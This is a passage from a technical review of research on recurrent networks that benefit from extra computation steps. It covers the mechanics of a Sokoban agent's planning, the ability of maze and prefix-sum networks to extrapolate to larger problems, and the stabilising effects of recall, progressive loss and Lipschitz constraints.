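They argue that training encourages pacing because it gives the network time to develop its plan. If so, the plan should be worse than usual at the start of a cycle and improve faster than usual during it. Since plans also change during an episode, they paired each step in a cycle with the same timestep in another, randomly chosen episode where the agent was not in a cycle at that point.

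| Measure of the decoded box plan | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in length per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Gain in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

The figures match both predictions. However, a poor plan has more room to improve than a good one, and the pairing controlled only for time, so plans this poor might improve just as fast when the agent isn't pacing. The comparison shows that the plan improves during cycles, but not that the agent paces in order to improve it.

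If pacing gives the agent computation it lacks, adding thinking steps before play should reduce the pacing. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps of play. In the smaller DRC(1,1), extra thinking steps removed about 60%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced individual cycles, making the agent take N thinking steps just as it was about to begin a cycle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution, on the same path it had originally taken after the cycle.

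These results also allow a less purposeful explanation. The agent may turn back simply because its plan is still changing and it now prefers another direction. Waiting would prevent this too, by letting the plan settle before the agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues describe something like this in a level with two equally good paths, where the agent took three steps to the right, went back to where it started and then went left.

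A retraining experiment helps separate the explanations. New DRC(3,3) agents trained for 800 million steps with an added no-op action that leaves the agent where it is. The penalty for each move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the agent. An agent that paces to gain time should stand still instead when the penalty for doing so is smaller, without spending more time overall.

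As the penalty for no-ops shrank, the agents used more of them, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or no-ops stayed about the same or fell slightly. The agents still sometimes walked in cycles, and Taufeeque and colleagues think a small fraction of cycles may be accidental.

The share of medium levels solved also fell from 70% to 60%. Taufeeque and colleagues call this similar performance, but a loss of ten points is about twice the gain from six thinking steps. The drop also makes the cycle counts harder to compare, because the agents no longer played equally well. The experiment supports the idea that pacing gives the agent extra time, but it provides no evidence that an easier way to wait produces a better player.

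Even if training favours pacing for this reason, the network may not represent the fact that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle. The agent still solves more levels when experimenters make it wait, so pacing doesn't give it all the time it could use.

### How the network builds a route

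Probes can show that a plan grows, but not why. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the weights of the same trained DRC(3,3). They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold information about future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

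To test this classification, the researchers repeatedly erased what some channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To check whether this difference was only due to the number of channels erased, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

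Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the probe's best result of 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, direct editing worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten steps, and others are long-term, covering moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross a square moving right and another will later cross it moving down, a long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the information passes into a short-term channel.

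In a level with one box and a target below and to the right of it, the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally good. The network begins with fragments of a route at both ends. Filters in the encoder respond to the box by activating path channels on a few squares near it, for the opening pushes, and respond to the target in the same way, for the closing pushes.

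Filters in the recurrent layers, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the fragments. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would land. A backward kernel extends a route from the target towards the box. The kernels therefore contain the part of Sokoban's rules that determines where a box ends up after a push.

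Other kernels let a route turn by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets add negative values to the path channels, and these values stop the route from extending further at those squares.

Negative values can also remove a route the network has already built, by spreading back along it through the same kernels that extended it. On one 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target passed a possible turning, turned later and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back and weakened the route until the earlier turning became active instead. The new branch then joined a route coming from the box.

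Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values near that wall positive. The bad route then stayed in the network's plan, which went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had just lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values there also help choose between routes and avoid trapping boxes.

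When two routes require pushing the same box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger stays active. In the level with two equally good routes, both are visible by the second tick. On the sixth tick, the network settles on pushing down at the box's square, because the "box down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "box right" channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar level with the connections between those two sets of channels removed, both routes stayed active.

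The agent has to make its first move after three ticks, so in this example it would move before the network had chosen a route. One thinking step would add the three ticks the network still needs. An early move may do no harm if the agent still has to walk to the box, but an agent already standing next to the box may push it the wrong way.

The path channels do not appear to record route length. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect in fewer updates. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network picked the longer route, whose straight final stretch reached the target with a stronger signal. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network picked the shorter one.

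The network still has to turn the chosen box route into moves for the agent. Agent channels copy the route, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand to push the box, and extend a path from there to the agent's current position. Another group of channels picks out the next move at the agent's square, and a third spreads it over the whole board for the final layers to read. After each move, the new position of the agent or box cancels the part of the plan just completed.

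Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other separately trained DRC(3,3) networks, most of which also showed the same suppression between directions. But they do not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. This leaves part of the effect of waiting unexplained, because some of the changes after a wait, including the longer solution described earlier, come from moving the boxes in a different order. The researchers also found that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

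### Parallel search from both ends

Bush and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by tracking the decoded arrows from tick to tick. They saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places during the same tick, and likened this to parallel bidirectional search. Bidirectional search can save work because two partial routes only have to meet in the middle. Standard planning programs extend one position at a time, whereas a convolutional layer updates every square at once.

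Taufeeque and colleagues later examined an agent's weights and found support for much of this description. Forward and backward kernels extend routes from both ends, and convolution applies them across the board in parallel. The two groups studied separately trained agents, one of which received the board as symbols and the other as an image, so the agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

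Bush and colleagues go further and suggest that the agent evaluates its plans. In one of their examples, the plan at first sends a box down a corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan moves the box by a longer route. In other examples, two boxes initially have routes to the same target before the network redirects one to another target. Negative values spreading back from walls can explain how the network drops a route that hits an obstacle. It is less clear how they would let the network detect that the agent couldn't get behind a box to push it, or that one box would cut off another.

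Bush and colleagues handcrafted these levels to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often such revisions happen. Some of the levels changed during play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another route in all five examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives. The suppression between directions could produce this behaviour, because an established route would hold back a new one, but neither group tested this. Neither group found separate complete plans that the network scores and compares, so whether the process counts as search depends on the definition.

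### When the benefit appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit of eight thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. The benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly faded on medium ones. They speculate that the agent learns when to take more time on medium levels, but it also had fewer medium levels left to solve, since its solve rate without thinking steps rose from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 76.6% at the end. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans a probe could read more accurately also gained more from five thinking steps. This correlation fits the view that waiting helps by improving the plan, but it doesn't prove it, because many abilities develop together early in training.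 In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the suppression between competing directions emerged between 10 and 19 million training steps, within the period when most of the benefit appeared.

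## Can maze and puzzle networks solve larger problems by iterating longer?

With enough extra iterations, some deep-thinking networks solve bit-string problems 16 times as long as those they trained on, and mazes more than 20 times as wide. In chess, where harder puzzles use the same 8×8 board, extra iterations barely improve the results. More iterations made no visible difference when the same kind of network played board wargames.

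### What the networks have to work out

A prefix sum modulo two records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 101101, it works out like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer (total modulo two) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the first bit changes to 0, all six answers flip, giving 001001. A network therefore can't compute the last answer from only the last few bits.

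The maze generator starts with a grid of walled-off junctions and opens walls until all the junctions are connected, without creating loops, so exactly one route joins the start to the end. The stated size counts both junctions and the cells between them, so a 9×9 maze has only 5×5 junctions. Schwarzschild (2023) explains in *Deep Thinking Systems* that the image has a three-pixel border on each side, so a 9×9 maze, at two pixels per cell, is 24 pixels wide. A single wrong pixel in the network's answer counts as a failure, a rule already used for mazes in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021). The scores for strings must also be for whole strings, because some networks score zero and guessing would get half the bits right.

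For chess, the input is a stack of twelve 8×8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece. The network scores every square, and its move is the pair of squares with the highest scores. Lichess rates puzzles as if they were players, raising a puzzle's rating when someone fails to solve it and lowering it when someone succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on the puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that.

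### Slightly larger problems

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and 50,000 mazes of size 9×9, then tested them on strings of 40 and 44 bits and 13×13 mazes. They first compared recurrent networks, run without extra iterations, with feed-forward networks of the same depth.

| Test | Layers | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit strings | 40 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
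| 40-bit strings | 44 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| 40-bit strings | 48 | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| 13×13 mazes | 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 13×13 mazes | 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 13×13 mazes | 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

The recurrent networks did better at every depth despite having fewer weights, but both kinds of network failed on most of the larger problems. Extra iterations made a much bigger difference. Networks trained on strings with 10 iterations solved more than 90% of the longer strings when they ran for up to 16 iterations. Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes at 20 iterations and more than 70% at 25.

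With 10 iterations, a network has 44 layers, enough to cover a whole 40-bit string, yet it solves only about 31% of these strings. The improvement from additional iterations therefore can't come from greater reach. The extra iterations may instead let the network finish combining information it has already received.

Making a feed-forward network deeper was no substitute for iterating a recurrent network longer. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and neither came from the deepest network. Feed-forward networks can solve longer strings and larger mazes nearly perfectly when they are trained on them directly.

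On problems of the size used in training, extra iterations lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. There was little room for improvement because both kinds of network already solved more than 99% of those strings and 97% of those mazes.

### Much larger problems

Bansal and colleagues compared networks with and without recall and progressive loss, and tested them on longer strings and larger mazes than before. The training problems were as small and easy as before. The recurrent networks trained with at most 30 iterations, and the feed-forward networks were as deep as a recurrent network run for 30 iterations. The table gives the highest accuracy for each kind of network, averaged over several networks, with the iteration at which it occurred in brackets.

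| Test | Feed-forward | Plain | Plain, progressive loss | Recall | Recall, progressive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit strings | 27.2% | 94.6% (42) | 97.7% (27) | 99.97% (46) | 99.96% (26) |
| 512-bit strings | 0% | 0% | 11.3% (171) | 96.2% (466) | 97.1% (237) |
| 13×13 mazes | 38.2% | 85.6% (40) | 86.1% (38) | 99.9% (94) | 99.9% (70) |
| 59×59 mazes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82.7% (999) | 97.3% (984) |
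| Harder chess puzzles | 61.2% | 78.8% (32) | 82.3% (43) | 82.1% (29) | 82.7% (57) |

Plain networks do quite well on the smaller increases in size but fail almost completely on the larger ones, where only networks with recall succeed. Many plain networks also lose accuracy when they run too long, which recall largely prevents on strings and mazes.

The results for 48-bit strings and 13×13 mazes provide little evidence about whether extra iterations help the best networks, which use recall and progressive loss. Their accuracy on 48-bit strings peaks at 26 iterations, fewer than in training, and a representative network solved 13×13 mazes in 22 iterations on average. The 512-bit strings and 59×59 mazes do test the effect of running longer, because accuracy on them peaks at about 8 and 33 times the number of iterations used in training, respectively.

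Bansal and colleagues excluded from these averages any network that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training data, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. This is reasonable for studying what a successful network can do, but someone training a new one should expect a higher failure rate than the table suggests.

Performance on somewhat larger problems is also a poor guide to performance on much larger ones. When Bansal and colleagues tried a different loss that put increasing weight on later iterations, their networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

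They also tested 100 mazes of size 201×201, and their network solved 74. The strict scoring rule matters here: in 20 of the 26 failures, only one pixel was wrong, and no maze had more than seven errors. The largest example was a single 801×801 maze, which a network solved after 20,000 iterations. (The picture's caption gives 10,000, but only 20,000 matches the stated depth of 100,004 layers.)

Later studies have confirmed some of these findings. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) tested one of the maze networks that Bansal's group released, using 32 mazes of each size. The network solved every 9×9 maze from iteration 25 through 120. On 33×33 mazes, the share it solved was still rising at iteration 120, four times the number of iterations used in training.

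A maze network of a different design also keeps making progress beyond its training length. The network in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) uses attention, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others at each step. Its attention moved along the route from the start, and when the researchers ran it for twice as many steps as in training, the attention continued along the rest of the route. This is weaker evidence than a correct answer, because it shows only which parts of the image the network gave the most weight.

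All the mazes that Schwarzschild's and Bansal's groups used have only one route, so a network can solve them without comparing route lengths. High accuracy on huge mazes therefore doesn't show that a network would find the shortest path in a maze with loops. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks which extrapolate can still suffer from goal misgeneralization, meaning they learn a goal that matches the intended one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Training on more diverse data fixed some of the failures but did not make the networks better at extrapolating.

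### How many iterations a larger problem needs

For networks with recall and progressive loss, the table compares the iteration counts that Bansal and colleagues report with the fewest iterations in which a signal could cross the string or maze. This minimum assumes that a signal can travel five positions per iteration, plus four outside the shared block. For mazes, it is the number of iterations needed to cross from corner to corner, ignoring walls.

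| Problem | Minimum for a signal to cross | Iterations reported |
|---|---|---|
| 48-bit string | 9 | 26 |
| 512-bit string | 102 | 237 |
| 13×13 maze | 5 | 70 |
| 59×59 maze | 23 | 984 |
| 201×201 maze | 80 | 2,000 |
| 801×801 maze | 320 | 20,000 |

For strings, the number of iterations needed to reach peak accuracy grows roughly in proportion to length. A 512-bit string is 10.7 times as long as a 48-bit one, and accuracy peaks after 9.1 times as many iterations. At 237 iterations, the answer has advanced about two bits per iteration, a bit less than half the maximum speed. Schwarzschild and colleagues had expected linear growth, and in their own networks the early bits of the answer settled first and the last ones only at the end.

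Bansal and colleagues found further support for this by changing one bit of a 48-bit string after the network had finished. The number of iterations the network needed to correct its answer fell linearly as the changed bit got closer to the end of the string, where fewer parts of the answer depended on it.

For mazes, the iteration counts are much further above the minimum, and they grow faster than the width. A 59×59 maze is 4.5 times as wide as a 13×13 one, but the peak comes after 14 times as many iterations. This is probably because routes wind. A procedure that traces corridors has to follow their bends, even though a signal can go straight through walls, since a filter covers wall pixels as well as open ones. A 59×59 maze has 900 junctions, and a route through all of them would be about 3,600 pixels long, compared with 117 for the direct crossing. The longest possible route grows with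 the maze's area, so doubling the width can make it about four times as long.

An experiment with dilated filters fits this explanation. A dilated filter has gaps between the pixels it reads, so each layer covers a greater distance without extra weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that dilation raised the accuracy of 36-layer recurrent networks on 13×13 mazes from 23.0% to 50.5%. Even without dilation, 36 layers are enough to carry information straight across such a maze, a distance of 25 pixels, so the benefit can't come only from reaching the far side. Dilation may also let the network follow a route in fewer layers, because each layer moves information further.

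However, these iteration counts are rough. Once accuracy levels off, small random differences determine which iteration scores highest, so the peak for 13×13 mazes can be at iteration 70 even though the average maze takes 22. The peaks for 59×59 mazes are both just under 1,000, apparently close to the longest run that Bansal and colleagues tried on that size. For the two largest sizes, the counts are how long they ran the network, which may be longer than necessary.

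A better measure is the iteration at which each pixel's answer stops changing. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* reports an average of 6.2 iterations per pixel on 9×9 mazes and 19.7 on 33×33 mazes. The average rises 3.2-fold when the maze is 3.7 times as wide, so it grows roughly in proportion to width. Solving the whole maze takes many more iterations because a single late pixel makes the answer wrong.

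### Why chess puzzles are different

In chess, every piece can affect every square of the output after one iteration, because the farthest squares are seven steps apart and a network that runs its shared block only once has eight layers in total. If extra iterations help, they must do so through more processing, since they bring in no new part of the board.

The recurrent networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained with 20 iterations solved about 74% of the harder puzzles. Running them for up to 24 iterations raised this by at most one percentage point, judging by a plot in Schwarzschild's dissertation whose scale runs from 74.1% to 74.9%. Feed-forward networks of similar depth scored between 61% and 69%.

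In the later experiments by Bansal and colleagues, accuracy on the same range of puzzles rose to about 82%, but most of that improvement didn't come from running longer. Networks with recall and the ordinary loss did best at 29 iterations, one fewer than in training. Adding progressive loss moved the peak to 57 iterations but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The two sets of networks were also trained differently, so even this small gain may not come from the extra iterations.

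Repeating a shared block seems to help with chess, even though running it for more iterations doesn't. On the harder puzzles, the best recurrent networks scored 21.5 percentage points higher than the feed-forward ones. About half of that gap already existed on unseen puzzles as hard as those used in training, where recurrent networks with recall solved 94% and feed-forward networks 83%. On still harder puzzles, Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling on performance that neither recall nor progressive loss removed.

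One possible reason is that human difficulty ratings can't show why a puzzle is hard. People may fail a puzzle because the winning line is long, or because the first move looks unnatural. More iterations might help with a long line, but a network that has never learned to recognise an unusual kind of move could keep overlooking it.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) proposes a better test, which keeps the input size fixed and uses puzzles for which a known algorithm needs a definite, increasing number of rounds. Chess puzzles meet only the first condition. The paper argues that success on larger inputs is a separate matter that depends on whether a network's procedure works the same way at any size. By that standard, the string and maze results are mainly evidence about generalization to larger inputs. But input size doesn't fully explain those results, since networks whose receptive field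 already covered an entire 40-bit string solved many more of these strings after a few extra iterations.

Sudoku is closer to this kind of test because the grid always has 81 cells and a puzzle with more blanks is usually harder. Schwarzschild describes early experiments in which networks with recall, trained on 20,000 easy Sudokus, could solve harder ones. In one example, the network completed the grid after 33 iterations. This suggests that longer runs may help on a board of fixed size, but he gives no solve rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

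### Recall networks in board wargames

On strings, mazes and chess puzzles, the network learns from correct answers. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) tried a network with recall in a game where it had to learn from its own play. Two players move units across hexagonal tiles, fight when opposing units are next to each other, and compete to control tiles worth victory points. Terrain makes some tiles harder to cross or easier to defend.

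The network was trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself using a search through possible moves, and learns to predict the moves the search selects and the final result. The plan was to train it on small maps with few iterations, then have it play on larger maps with more iterations, as had been done with the maze networks.

With the search choosing its moves, the network won 92.8% of games as the first player and 80.4% as the second on randomly generated 5×5 maps. Its opponent was a simple program that always heads for the nearest victory point.

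To test larger maps, Palma and colleagues simplified the game to flat terrain, one unit and one randomly placed victory point. They trained several networks on 5×5 maps and tested them on maps up to 12×12, playing three sets of 100 games for each result. The best recurrent network used 30 iterations and was trained with progressive loss alone. Its win rate fell sharply as the maps grew, and running it for more iterations had no visible effect. An ordinary network with 12 separate blocks did better, although it was only as deep as six iterations of the recurrent one.

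Palma and colleagues suggest that solving part of a maze gives direct information about the whole, while what a network learns in a small wargame may not carry over as easily to a larger one. They also note that their networks had only 1,100 training steps, compared with 700,000 for the original AlphaZero. The networks may therefore not have learned a procedure worth repeating, so the result is weak evidence about what a well-trained network could do.

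As in chess, the network can already carry information between any two tiles without the extra iterations. Opposite sides of a 12×12 map are 11 tiles apart in a straight line, and a network running six iterations has more than 24 layers. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the failure, because the Sokoban agent does benefit from extra steps, though mostly on boards of the size it trained on.

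*Beyond Interpolation* (2025) found a related pattern in agents that learned logic puzzles by reinforcement learning. Some agents had a memory that carried over from move to move, and others used only the current board. The agents with memory did better on slightly larger puzzles, but those without it did better on much larger ones and solved a few 16 times as large. The agents were trained separately, so the comparison shows a difference between designs, not the effect of giving one network more steps.

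Schwarzschild describes a more direct test that his group had under way in 2023. A deep-thinking network would learn chess by playing against itself, and then two copies with identical weights would play each other, with only one running extra iterations. The board would stay the same size, so any advantage would have to come from the extra computation.

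## Why do some networks get worse when they iterate too long?

A deep-thinking network that receives its puzzle only once usually loses accuracy when it runs for many more iterations than it was trained on. Recall, which feeds the puzzle back in at every iteration, prevents this on strings and mazes. On chess puzzles, recall works only when combined with progressive loss. Even networks with recall can be unstable, depending on their design and on random variation between training runs. Later researchers have therefore limited how strongly each iteration can change the state, or looked for the best time to stop.

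### The test for overthinking

Bansal and colleagues tested for overthinking on 48-bit strings and 13×13 mazes. Plain networks solve most of these problems, so a later drop in accuracy would be visible. The researchers tracked accuracy far past the 30 iterations used in training, and did the same for chess puzzles slightly harder than those in training.

| Network | Strings and mazes | Chess puzzles |
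|---|---|---|
| Plain | Accuracy peaks, then collapses | Falls sharply after about 70 iterations |
| Progressive loss only | Accuracy peaks, then collapses | Falls sharply after about 70 iterations |
| Recall only | Stays flat | Falls sharply after about 70 iterations |
| Recall and progressive loss | Stays flat | Stays flat |

Plain networks do best some way past their training length, so extra iterations help before they do harm.

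The collapse also happens on small problems, so problem size isn't the cause. Bansal and colleagues also ran the networks on 24-bit strings, which are shorter than those in training. The networks solved them in fewer than 30 iterations, but the ones without recall lost accuracy when they kept iterating.

### A one-number example

A network's state consists of thousands of numbers, but a single number is enough to show how repetition can do damage. Suppose each iteration replaces x with

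x′ = ax + b

The fixed point, the value that this update leaves unchanged, is x* = b/(1 − a). Each iteration multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a, so after n iterations

xₙ − x* = aⁿ(x₀ − x*)

The distance shrinks towards zero if a is between 0 and 1, and grows without limit if a is greater than 1. The table starts from x₀ = 0 with b = 1, and also shows how an error of 0.01 in the starting value changes over the iterations.

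| Iterations | x, a = 0.9 | x, a = 1.02 | Error, a = 0.9 | Error, a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 | 10.9 | 0.0035 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 9.58 | 40.6 | 0.0004 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 312 | 0.0000003 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 billion | Practically zero | 4 million |

With a = 1.02, the error hasn't doubled by iteration 30. A network trained on runs of 30 iterations could have this flaw and still give correct answers, and the flaw would become obvious only on a much longer run. In a real network, the state can change in many directions, each with its own rate of growth or shrinkage, and growth in one of them can be enough to spoil the answer.

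Bansal and colleagues measured how much the state changed from one iteration to the next on 13×13 mazes. The changes got smaller in networks with recall and exploded in those without it.

The example also shows why a network can lose the puzzle. In a plain network, the puzzle enters only once, as the starting value x₀, and no value of a both preserves it and removes errors. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, x approaches 10 from any starting value, which erases the puzzle. With a = 1.02, differences between starting values grow, but so do errors. With a = 1 and b = 0, x keeps its starting value, but it also keeps every error added later.

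If the puzzle enters through b instead, this conflict disappears. With a = 0.9, x settles at 10b, which depends on the puzzle but not on the starting value or early errors. Recall gives a network this kind of input.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* proves a related result for networks, under mild assumptions. For almost any choice of weights, a network without recall has only isolated fixed points. The puzzle can determine which fixed point the network reaches, but not where the fixed points are. Near a stable fixed point, the input's influence also shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations, so training gets very little information about how to reach the right fixed point.

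Isolated fixed points could be enough in principle, because the answers to these puzzles are discrete too. But 32-bit strings have about 4.3 billion different answers, and the network would need a separate fixed point for each. It would also need new ones for longer strings, whose states contain more numbers. This fits the same paper's results for small looped transformers run for 500 iterations. A transformer is a network in which each position can draw information from every other position, and a looped one applies the same layers repeatedly. Without recall, these networks solved none of the 512-bit strings in any configuration, but they solved some Sudoku and chess puzzles, where the board stays the same size.

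A third possible cause is that the network may learn behaviour that is useful only at a certain point in the run, such as an operation suited to iteration five. This can't happen in the example, where the update is the same at every iteration. Ordinary training allows it because every run starts from the beginning and only the answer at iteration 30 is scored. The training loss also doesn't penalise a network whose answer deteriorates at iteration 31.

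### What recall repairs

Write φₖ for the state after k iterations, x for the puzzle, p for the layer that first processes it and r for the shared block. A plain network computes φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁). With recall, the computation becomes

φ₀ = p(x)
φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x)

At each iteration, the network stacks the original puzzle on the current state, and an added convolutional layer reduces the stack to the size of the state. Bansal and colleagues argue that this layer's extra weights don't explain the improvement, since making plain networks deeper or wider helps far less.

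One experiment tested whether recall lets a network recover from damage. It added random noise to the network's state after the first iteration on 13×13 mazes. The plain networks fell from 87% of mazes solved to none, and those with only progressive loss fell from 95% to none. The networks with recall still solved every maze, but the noise raised the average number of iterations they needed from 23.5 to 35.7 with the ordinary loss, and from 22.1 to 25.1 with progressive loss.

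The noise was much cruder than the small errors that accumulate in a normal run. Still, the experiment shows that without recall the network can't restore what it loses, because the state holds its only copy of the puzzle.

A network can still be unstable even if it receives the puzzle at every iteration. In the one-number example, b is added every time, but x still grows without bound when a = 1.02. On chess, networks with recall alone lose accuracy. The Sokoban agent receives the board at every tick and also fails some levels after long waits.

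### Progressive loss, step by step

Progressive loss trains the network to improve a partly computed state, whatever the number of iterations that produced it. For each batch of training puzzles, with m = 30, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and a random number k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n iterations from the start, without keeping the information needed to adjust the weights.
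3. Run k more iterations from the resulting state, now keeping that information, and read off an answer.
4. Run the network again from the start, for all m iterations, and read off another answer.
5. Measure the error of each answer: L_prog for the answer from step 3 and L_max for the answer from step 4.
6. Combine them as L = (1 − α) L_max + α L_prog.
7. Adjust the weights to reduce L.

The weight update for L_prog treats the state after n iterations as a constant, so training can reduce this part of the loss only by improving the last k iterations. Because n changes from batch to batch, those iterations must also work regardless of when in the run they start.

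Bansal and colleagues tried a few values of α for each task and chose 1 for strings, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

When added to recall, progressive loss mainly reduces the number of iterations needed on 512-bit strings. On 59×59 mazes, it raises accuracy and reduces the reported spread across separately trained networks from 15 percentage points to less than one. On chess, it prevents the late decline. Without recall, progressive loss doesn't prevent the collapse on strings and mazes, as we would expect if those networks no longer retain the puzzle.

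Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the random starting point matters. They set n to zero throughout, so the network still trained with varying numbers of iterations but always started from the beginning. Recall networks trained this way solved 90.3% of 512-bit strings, compared with 97.1% for the full procedure. This suggests that varying the number of iterations isn't enough, but the evidence is only moderate because the reported ranges overlap slightly.

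The procedure never trains on states beyond iteration 30, because n + k is at most m. Stability at iteration 1,000 therefore depends on how well the network generalises, and the training loss does not guarantee it.

### Bounding how much an iteration can stretch an error

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, found that recall networks often lack this stability. They trained 30 such networks on 32-bit strings and measured the factor by which each layer in the shared block could enlarge its input. This factor was usually greater than one, so the state could grow at every iteration until the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

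They redesigned the block so that it would bring any two states closer together. For some constant K below 1, called a Lipschitz constant, they wanted

‖r(φ, x) − r(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K‖φ − φ′‖

for every pair of states φ and φ′ and the same puzzle x. The double bars measure length, so the inequality limits how far apart the two states can be after an iteration. K plays the part of a in the one-number example.

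If the inequality holds, after m iterations two runs on the same puzzle are at most Kᵐ times as far apart as they were at the start. The distance between successive states shrinks at the same rate, so the state travels a finite total distance. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that each puzzle has exactly one fixed point and the network approaches it from any starting state.

The Lipschitz constant of a sequence of operations is at most the product of their individual constants, so Bear and colleagues limited each part of the block:

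- Convolutions: they divide the weights by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch an input, plus a small constant.
- Activation functions: they use only functions whose slope never exceeds one. This allows common choices such as ReLU and tanh but excludes GELU.
- Skip connections: an ordinary skip connection adds a layer's input φ to its output B(φ), which can stretch differences by more than one even if B shrinks them. They replace the sum with a weighted average, (1 − γ)φ + γB(φ), where the network learns a value of γ between 0 and 1 for each channel.

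The connection that feeds in the puzzle needs no limit. The puzzle doesn't change during a run, so this connection adds the same amount to both states and leaves the distance between them unchanged. In the one-number example, changing b likewise moves the fixed point but doesn't affect how fast x approaches it.

On 512-bit strings, 28 of the 30 constrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 2 of the 30 ordinary recall networks. This comparison probably understates how well the older design can perform, because Bear and colleagues used 32 channels to show that their design works in small networks, whereas Bansal and colleagues had used 400. Wider networks of the older design were more likely to learn the task, but their training was less stable and sometimes failed.

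The constraints may not account for the whole improvement. Bear and colleagues also changed the activation function, and in a smaller test with five networks of each kind, this change alone seemed to make ordinary recall networks better at long strings.

The guarantee is also incomplete, since Bear and colleagues describe their Lipschitz constant as approximate. When they analysed the older networks, they flattened each layer's filters into a matrix before calculating the norm. If the constraint uses the same calculation, it can underestimate how much a convolution stretches its input, because a filter's outputs overlap. For example, a filter with three weights of 1/√3 has a norm of 1 by this measure but multiplies a constant signal by √3, or about 1.73.

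Shrinking every difference also weakens useful signals along with errors. In a 512-bit string, information from the first bit takes about 100 iterations to reach the last. A signal would arrive with at most about 0.003% of its original strength if K = 0.9, and at most about 37% if K = 0.99. Bear and colleagues therefore aimed for a K just below one, which lets the network combine information over long distances but makes it settle more slowly.

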